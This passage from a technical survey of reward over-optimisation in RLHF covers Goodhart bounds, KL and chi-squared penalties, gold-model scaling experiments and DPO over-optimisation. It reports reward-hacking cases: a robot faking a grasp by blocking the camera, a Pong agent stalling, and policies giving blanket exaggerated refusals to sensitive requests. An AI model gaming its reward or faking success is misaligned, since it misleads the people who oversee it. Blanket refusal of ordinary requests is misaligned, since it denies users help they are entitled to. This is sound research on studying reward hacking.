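To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

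Random samples rarely contain extreme values, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors. Still, these reward models showed no sign of the extreme scores that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

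Penalising a different divergence would rule out the policy in the example. Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$ gives more weight to large probability ratios:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

The policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has an order-2 Rényi divergence of about 18 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the gain in learned reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

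### Errors that depend on the response

If real reward models have light-tailed errors and true reward still falls, the assumption of independence is probably false. Kwa and colleagues reach this conclusion about the earlier results of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, and suggest that the features that earn a policy undeserved reward may also make its responses worse.

Even unbiased errors can cause trouble. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true rewards are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses are scored perfectly. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, but the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that the true reward approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. It actually approaches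 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. Their point still holds, since the true reward levels off, whereas it would rise without limit if the errors were independent of it.

A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how true reward can fall. The reference policy gives three responses.

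| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The learned reward looks reliable, with a correlation of 0.88 with the true reward under the reference policy. Its only serious error is on a response that that policy rarely gives. The exact solution of the RLHF objective gives the following averages as the penalty weakens.

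| KL penalty weight $\beta$ | KL divergence | Probability of the hack | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 nats | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 nats | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.64 nats | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 nats | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.3 nats | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.9 nats | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, the policy raises the learned reward mainly by replacing fair responses with good ones. Once the fair responses have almost disappeared, it can raise the learned reward further only by replacing good responses with the hack. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) describes this geometrically. A policy can move in a direction that improves both rewards until it reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, where going further would require a negative probability.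 If it then moves along the edge to increase the learned reward, the true reward may fall.

This example has only three responses and tiny errors, so true reward can decline without a large output space or a heavy tail. The decline requires a response that the reference policy rarely produces and that has a higher learned reward than better responses.

### Correlation under the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy earned. In one of the paper's examples, a traffic simulator uses average speed as a proxy for short journey times. Higher average speed goes with shorter journey times in ordinary driving, but the optimised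 policy makes self-driving cars block the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves fast while everyone behind those cars waits.

They prove how much true reward a policy is guaranteed to gain. The argument is short if both rewards are rescaled to have mean zero and variance 1 under the reference policy. If their correlation is $c$, the learned reward can be split as

$$\hat r = c\,r^* + w$$

where $w$ is uncorrelated with $r^*$ and has variance $1-c^2$. When the policy changes from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to $\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much $w$ can contribute:

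$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}-1\right)w\right] \le \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-1$$

The gain in true reward is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is why Laidlaw and colleagues penalise the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, which is the average coverage coefficient from the earlier section minus 1. The correlation limits the average squared error under the reference policy, but a response with a probability of one in a million can have a huge error with little effect on that average. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it only lightly penalises shifting probability to such a response. Raising the response's probability to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.08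 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

In the example with three responses, the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ has a chi-squared divergence of 0.36. The bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.36 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.52. The policy that always gives the hack has a chi-squared divergence of 49, so the bound allows a loss of up to 2.4 standard deviations. The actual loss is 2.2.

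In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best weight for each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. This difference is small compared with the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, although the chi-squared results varied less.

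The usual RLHF penalty measures how far the policy's choices differ from the reference policy's in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies reach each situation. The two comparisons are equivalent for a single chatbot response, but over many steps, small changes in each choice can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's choices but led to dangerous glucose levels. Training with the new penalty improved on the reference policy in that simulation, while training with the usual one did not.

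### Catastrophe in large outcome spaces

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to proving that a large space of possibilities makes a learned reward dangerous. It studies an agent that receives a reward for outcomes. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome might be the entire future record of requests, data and logs. The designer has a true reward for every outcome but can give the agent only a proxy, which contains limited information about the true reward. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

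Marklund and colleagues call an average true reward catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$, set between the average true rewards of two baseline agents. The first agent acts without any information and is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second is highly capable but maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. It does much worse because it reshapes the world for no useful purpose.

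To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least the following number of bits about the true reward:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left(V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$, the expression in brackets is about 2.3 bits. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons could supply at most one bit each, which is not enough.

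The multiplication arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose each outcome is randomly given one of a million labels, and only outcomes with one particular label turn out to be attainable. The proxy then has to give its highest score to a good outcome within every label, which means getting a million separate choices right. Without this information, a less capable agent is safer. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent optimising even a proxy with very little information can do better than the uninformed agent if it optimises weakly enough, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

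The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This rules out the generalisation that reward models depend on. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards between cells. In the bound, the attainability of a whole cell then replaces that of a single outcome. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable under the same conditions. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable together or not at all, the bound stays the same.

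This is the weakest step in applying the result to language models. A cell might contain every correct and polite answer to a question, and a capable model can nearly always give one of them. Attainability is then close to 1, and the lower bound shrinks to a few bits. The result also assumes that true rewards are independent of what the environment makes possible, and that the designer fixes the proxy at the start. The theorem doesn't cover cases where new comparisons arrive during training or a person stops the agent. The result is more worrying for agents with long tasks in unpredictable environments than for a chatbot that writes one answer.

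### How the number of responses matters

A larger output space gives optimisation more chances to find a large error. If $N$ responses have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest error is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. For all $10^{2253}$ responses of 500 tokens, this is about 102 standard deviations. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens squares the number of responses but raises the largest error only to about 144 standard deviations.

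However, a policy would have to be able to reach that error. By the square-root limit, a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference can raise its average error by at most 4.5 standard deviations, whether the output space contains a million responses or $10^{2253}$. A larger output space therefore matters only if it lets training move the policy further from the reference.

The number of possible responses matters more when errors have heavier tails. Zhang and colleagues consider errors whose probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks like $e^{-t^\theta}$, where a smaller $\theta$ means a heavier tail. The largest of $N$ such errors grows in proportion to $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$. Doubling the response length from 500 to 1,000 tokens doubles $\log N$, so the largest error grows by a factor of about 1.4 for $\theta = 2$, as with normal errors, and by a factor of 4 for $\theta = 0.5$.

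In practice, the errors on similar responses are not independent. If a reward model overrates one confident answer, it probably overrates the same answer with a comma moved. Zhang and colleagues prove a second bound that depends on how many groups are needed to cover all the responses, with each group containing responses of nearly the same value. Adding responses that fall into existing groups does not add chances for a large error.

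For a linear reward model the limit is even simpler. If the estimated weights are wrong by a vector $\delta$ and no feature vector is longer than 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)| = |\delta\cdot\phi(x,y)| \le \|\delta\|$$

for every response, however many there are. If each of $d$ weights has an independent error of typical size $s$, then $\|\delta\|$ is about $s\sqrt d$. With GPT-2's 1,280 features, no response can have an error of more than about $36s$. With 100 features, the limit is about $10s$.

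Errors shared across many responses are smaller at their worst than independent errors, but a policy can find them more easily. If each response had its own independent error, training would have to discover each overrated response separately. When the reward model overrates confident wording in general, ordinary samples already contain many examples of it, and a single change to the policy can add it to every answer.

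## Measurements of over-optimisation

In theory, the true reward can rise, level off or fall as optimisation continues, so researchers need experiments to find out what happens with real reward models. Each experiment has to estimate the true reward using something other than the reward model used in training. Researchers have used human labellers, a second reward model trained on separate data, or a larger reward model that stands in for people.

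### Early evidence from summaries and dialogue

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes language models trained to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. One experiment used PPO with different KL penalties to optimise a series of policies against a reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for them fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the predictions were anti-correlated with what people chose.

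The series included an extreme policy, about 250 nats from the reference policy. The final policies in the same paper were only 14 and 18 nats away, and people preferred the smaller policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. Quality did decline, but the worst of the decline came long after a sensible developer would have stopped.

Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by their ROUGE score, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the learned reward models. ROUGE is not trained on comparisons, so optimisation can go wrong without a shortage of labels, simply because a measure differs from what people want.

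*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) measured over-optimisation without collecting new human judgements for every policy. It split its human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then optimised policies against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Among reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger ones were more robust.

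A gap between the two reward models' scores is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a fall in quality, because the policy may still be improving even if one model overestimates the improvement. The method also cannot detect errors that both models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

In their runs, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They explained this by arguing that if the policy changes by a small amount $\delta$, the reward changes in proportion to $\delta$, but the KL divergence grows as $\delta^2$. They guessed that this square-root trend might also be an upper limit on reward, which resembles the square-root limit in the previous section.

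### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the whole rise and fall with human judges is expensive. Distinguishing a policy that wins 60% of comparisons from one that wins 55%, at two standard errors, takes nearly 800 judgements of each policy, and plotting a curve requires many policies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. This was the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human rankings for InstructGPT.

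The gold model compared pairs of responses written by the policy and always marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 10% of which the researchers held back for validation. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against the proxies with PPO or best-of-N. Since the gold model could easily score any response, they could track both the gold and proxy rewards throughout. The proxies were smaller than the gold model to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, as Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

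The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the initial policy, two simple formulas described the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to each set of runs, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the initial gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly errors reduce it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks.

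| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that at the peak | 7.4 times that at the peak |

The researchers found the formulas by trying several shapes, not by deriving them from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), still fitted when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

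Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute part of the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional Goodhart, the selection of noise described in the previous section. They expect $\beta$ to come mostly from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy to responses where the proxy's learned patterns no longer hold. Their example is a proxy that keeps rewarding length after longer answers have stopped being better. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't separate the two kinds of error directly.

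Individual results vary a lot around the averages. One prompt in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, its top choice was a description of a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, its top choice was a definition of a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

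### What moved the peak

All the runs used the same prompts and the same kind of text, so the number of possible responses stayed the same, but the peak still moved when the reward model changed. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, optimising against a larger proxy gave a higher gold reward before the decline. For best-of-N, both constants changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly in proportion to its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. Under the best-of-N formula, halving $\beta$ with $\alpha$ fixed would double the peak reward and allow four times the KL divergence before the decline.

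More comparisons also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Larger proxies did not cross the threshold much sooner, which surprised the researchers because it contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

At these dataset sizes, the proxy was limited by too little information rather than too few training steps. Training it on 2,000 comparisons for four passes instead of one left the gold reward unchanged, while training it on 8,000 different comparisons made the gold reward much higher. The validation losses were 0.686 for one pass, 0.684 for four passes and 0.655 for the larger dataset, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

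With the same proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Because just two policy sizes were tested, this is only weak evidence that larger policies don't exploit a proxy's mistakes more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that none of their policies was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

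PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both while the gold reward was rising and while over-optimisation was lowering it. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence includes every change to the policy, even changes of wording that affect neither reward. A KL threshold for over-optimisation, such as 10 nats, therefore means little unless the method is specified.

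### Why the KL penalty did not help

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. To test this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies with several penalty weights. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same for every weight. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward.

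The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest *proxy* reward of any policy at its divergence. If the extra proxy reward is all error, the penalty increases the amount of error the policy collects per nat of divergence.

Stopping training before the true reward peaks still preserves the policy's gains, but finding the peak requires some measure of the true reward, which the penalty doesn't provide. The researchers caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but the researchers could not explain why.

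### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate proxy whose score could keep rising while quality falls. Quality can fall all the same. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three methods apply a loss $g$ to the margin $m$ between the implied rewards of the preferred and the rejected response:

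$$g_{\text{DPO}}(m) = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad g_{\text{IPO}}(m) = (m-1)^2, \qquad g_{\text{SLiC}}(m) = \max(0,\,1-m)$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas IPO's rises again once the margin exceeds 1.

Each model was trained with seven penalty weights, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose with the KL divergence and then fell. The 1B model diverged most and deteriorated almost immediately. The 6.9B model declined less, and with IPO it barely declined, if at all. With weak penalties, most runs of the 6.9B model were at their best after training on a quarter of the human comparisons and got worse with further training.

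Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well as their formula, and it has the same form as their best-of-N formula. Performance therefore rises and then falls under direct methods too, but these data don't show which of the two formulas fits better.

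Response length explained part of the over-optimisation. Length accounted for much more of the implied reward in the 1B model than in the larger models, perhaps because weaker models rely more on the simplest features. But a version of DPO with a length correction also over-optimised. The problem was also hard to detect from the usual training statistics, since accuracy in predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the win rate for DPO and SLiC.

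Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness shown by Song and colleagues' counterexample, where DPO moved probability to a third response without changing its loss. In their own version, the reference policy gives responses A, B and C equally often, and one label ranks A above B while another ranks B above A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable, even if the policy almost always gives C, which neither label covers.

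They relate this to coverage, since preference data covers a minuscule part of all possible prompts and responses. The effect also occurs in their much smaller examples. Besides the case with three responses, they built a small decision tree with three actions at each step and trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data. This can happen even if only one possible response is unlabelled.

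### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, based on their limit from the previous section. They predict that the largest gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The part with $K$ is the square-root limit. The part with $M$ comes from their model of independent, normally distributed rewards, with mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a probability $p$ that a response is relevant to a given prompt.

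Since labels reveal nothing about other responses in this model, no policy can gain more on average than it would by always choosing the best relevant response among the labelled ones, of which there are at most $2M$. Let $Z$ be the amount by which that response's reward exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none exceeds it. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, so for any $t>0$

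$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] \;\le\; \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

and the best choice of $t$ turns the right-hand side into $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

A matching construction shows that the limit has the right order. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses uses all $M$ comparisons and gives the full ranking of those responses. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1$, this ranks about 775 responses, and the best of them is about 3.2 standard deviations above average, compared with the limit of 5.2.

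The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. With $p=1$, a ten-thousandfold increase in comparisons, from 300,000 to 3 billion, raises the limit by 30%, from 5.2 to 6.7 standard deviations. Increasing the comparisons from 300,000 to the 26 million pairs behind the newer Skywork reward models would raise it by 16%. The limit on useful KL divergence also grows slowly, by only about 0.7 nats each time the number of comparisons doubles. Extra data helps more when few labelled responses are relevant to each prompt. At $p=0.001$, the same increase from 300,000 to 3 billion raises the limit by 56%.

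To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family as the gold standard. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 chatbot prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and paired them off, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and used each proxy to choose among them.

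For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any $N$. They also tried exponential reweighting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses the probability it would have under the exact solution of the RLHF objective. In some runs the gold model's labels were exact, and in others they followed the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. The table shows how much of the variation ($R^2$) different functions of $M$ explained in four of the ten settings.

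| Proxy | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

Across all ten settings, the predicted function explained 97% to 99% of the variation with exact labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones.

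### How far to trust the logarithmic law

The experiment is good evidence that returns grow roughly in proportion to $\log M$. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fits far worse in every setting. Human data also fit this pattern. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, each doubling of the number of human comparisons between 8,000 and 64,000 raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

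The square root is much less certain. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ are almost linear functions of each other, with a squared correlation of about 0.998 over ten evenly spaced points. $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the 0.6B proxy with noisy labels, while the tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with exact labels. The choice only matters outside the measured range. Increasing the number of comparisons ten-thousandfold beyond 300,000 would add about 1.1 times the gain in gold reward seen between 600 and 300,000 if the square root is right, and about 1.5 times that gain if the plain logarithm is right.

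The fitted curves, $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$, also have a free intercept $a$ that doesn't come from the theory. They test the shape of the growth but not its size, so the 30% figure describes the theoretical limit and isn't a forecast from the data.

A harder problem is that the theory doesn't describe the experiment. The 128 test prompts and their responses were new, so a policy that could learn only about labelled responses would have gained practically nothing. All of the measured gain came from generalisation, which the theory rules out unless "response" means a type of response that recurs across prompts.

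The choice of pairs raises a similar difficulty. The theory's construction compares every response with every other, but the experiment used each response in only one pair. With independent rewards, such data identifies the winner of each pair but gives no way to rank the winners. The winner's reward is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so under the theory's assumptions the gain could not exceed that for any number of pairs.

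The limit itself also fits the measurements awkwardly. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses uses about 8 nats. With $p=1$, $\log(1+2M)$ passes 8 at around 1,500 comparisons. More data should not raise the limit after that, yet the fitted curves keep rising up to 300,000 comparisons. The $M$ term stays below 8 nats over the whole range only if $p$ is below about 0.005, and the experiment did not measure $p$.

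The logarithm is therefore an empirical regularity, and the selection model is an analogy for it and not yet an explanation, though none of this makes the measurements wrong. Aouad and colleagues call the match with such a simple task surprising. The logarithmic pattern may have more ordinary causes. They added comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so the variety of prompts grew along with $M$. The smallest dataset also fitted into a single training step, whereas the largest took 500. The earlier test with repeated passes suggests that extra steps alone don't help much, but that test used other models and began at 2,000 comparisons.

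The theory doesn't explain the decline in true reward either. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the labels, so any policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward. More optimisation then brings smaller gains in expected true reward but never reduces it. The declines in the other experiments come from proxies that are worse than the best estimate.

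Aouad and colleagues took all their labels from a reward model and did not train a policy. Unlike reinforcement learning, reweighting 8,192 samples from the reference policy can't produce new responses. They leave both human preferences and policy training to future work.

### Whether people see the same decline

The 2020 summarisation experiment is the clearest case of over-optimisation measured with human judges. Labellers compared the policies' summaries directly, and their preference fell as the reward model's score kept rising. The experiment covers only one task, with short texts and a 1.3B reward model, which is small by current standards. Rafailov and colleagues also cite the *AlpacaFarm* project as a user study of over-optimisation.

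The human evidence for dialogue is more ambiguous. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of their policies during training and converted the results into Elo scores. The policies improved considerably, but by amounts that didn't match the reward model's predictions. This mismatch shows that the reward was miscalibrated, but the researchers did not report a fall in quality. They attribute a significant part of the mismatch to responses unlike the training data.

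*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a more specific kind of over-optimisation. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as urging users to seek therapy when they expressed mild displeasure. Crowdworkers collecting harmlessness data were asked to pick the *more* harmful of two responses, so the data showed in detail what to avoid but hardly ever showed what a thoughtful reply would look like. A flat refusal was enough for a very high score. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The data lacked comparisons between good replies to difficult requests, which occupy a small and identifiable region of the output space.

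Gold-model experiments could miss errors that people would notice. In the riddle about holes and water, for example, the gold model preferred the pothole to the sponge. The gold model and its proxies are all language models fine-tuned in similar ways, so they may make the same mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton list this correlation among the reasons their results might not transfer. The experiments also leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

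Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average proxy reward to be about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further from the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later found much the same using scores from a gold reward model instead of human judgements.

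## Whether the difficulty grows with the size of the output

If the number of possible outputs causes the difficulty, tasks with larger outputs should need more labels, produce larger reward errors and lead to over-optimisation sooner. A clean test would vary only the output size and keep the task, the labellers and the reward model the same. Few experiments come close, so most of the evidence comes from comparing tasks that also differ in other ways.

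### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, and their policies did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. They used 5,500 comparisons for each of seven Atari games, with more mixed results. They also trained a policy to do a backflip, which had no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

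The number of possible action sequences in these tasks is enormous, even though the agent has few options at any moment. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), agents had 18 actions to choose from at each step. The expert's games of Beamrider averaged about 9,700 steps, and there are roughly $10^{12{,}000}$ action sequences of that length, compared with $10^{2253}$ responses of 500 tokens. A simulated robot's motor commands vary continuously, so it has infinitely many ways to attempt a backflip. If the number of possible outputs determined how many labels a task needs, the backflip would have needed the most.

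The reward in the robot tasks was a simple function of distances, positions and velocities. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a handwritten reward for the backflip, a short formula combining backward spin, height, motor effort and backward movement. The formula took two hours to write and produced a less elegant flip than the human comparisons did.

Christiano and colleagues also tested how long a clip of the robot's behaviour each comparison should show. With the same number of simulated labels, clips of one or two seconds worked much better than single frames. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. The time human judges needed grew roughly in proportion to clip length, except for very short clips, where they first had to work out what was happening. A larger output can therefore make each label more informative, at least while people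 can still grasp it quickly.

Agents exploited learned rewards in these settings too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept volleys going indefinitely. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. The researchers found no persistent exploitation in any of the nine games when they kept adding new labels during training.

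This comparison nearly isolates the effect of novelty, because the games and their possible actions were the same in both conditions, but only the continuing labels covered the behaviour that the new agents discovered. The nine games also had the same 18 actions, clip length and maximum of 6,800 labels, yet the results varied widely. Agents became superhuman at Pong and Enduro, but made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without expert demonstrations, because random play rarely reached anything worth comparing.

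Exploitation can also result from limits on what labellers can see. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. More comparisons from the same camera angle might only have reinforced the behaviour.

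### Reward models and long text

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test of length, using text. They had a language model answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of each answer and a correct or harmless counterpart at the same place in another copy. A judge had to choose the copy with the correct or harmless statement. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{5{,}100}$ possible answers of 1,000 tokens and about $10^{40{,}900}$ of 8,000 tokens.

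GPT-4o, which wrote out its judgments, was generally less accurate on longer answers and missed more errors in the middle of an answer. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model, which gives each answer a score, was largely unaffected by length, though it detected errors near the end more often. Both models judged the same texts, so the size of the output space cannot explain why only GPT-4o got worse as answers got longer.

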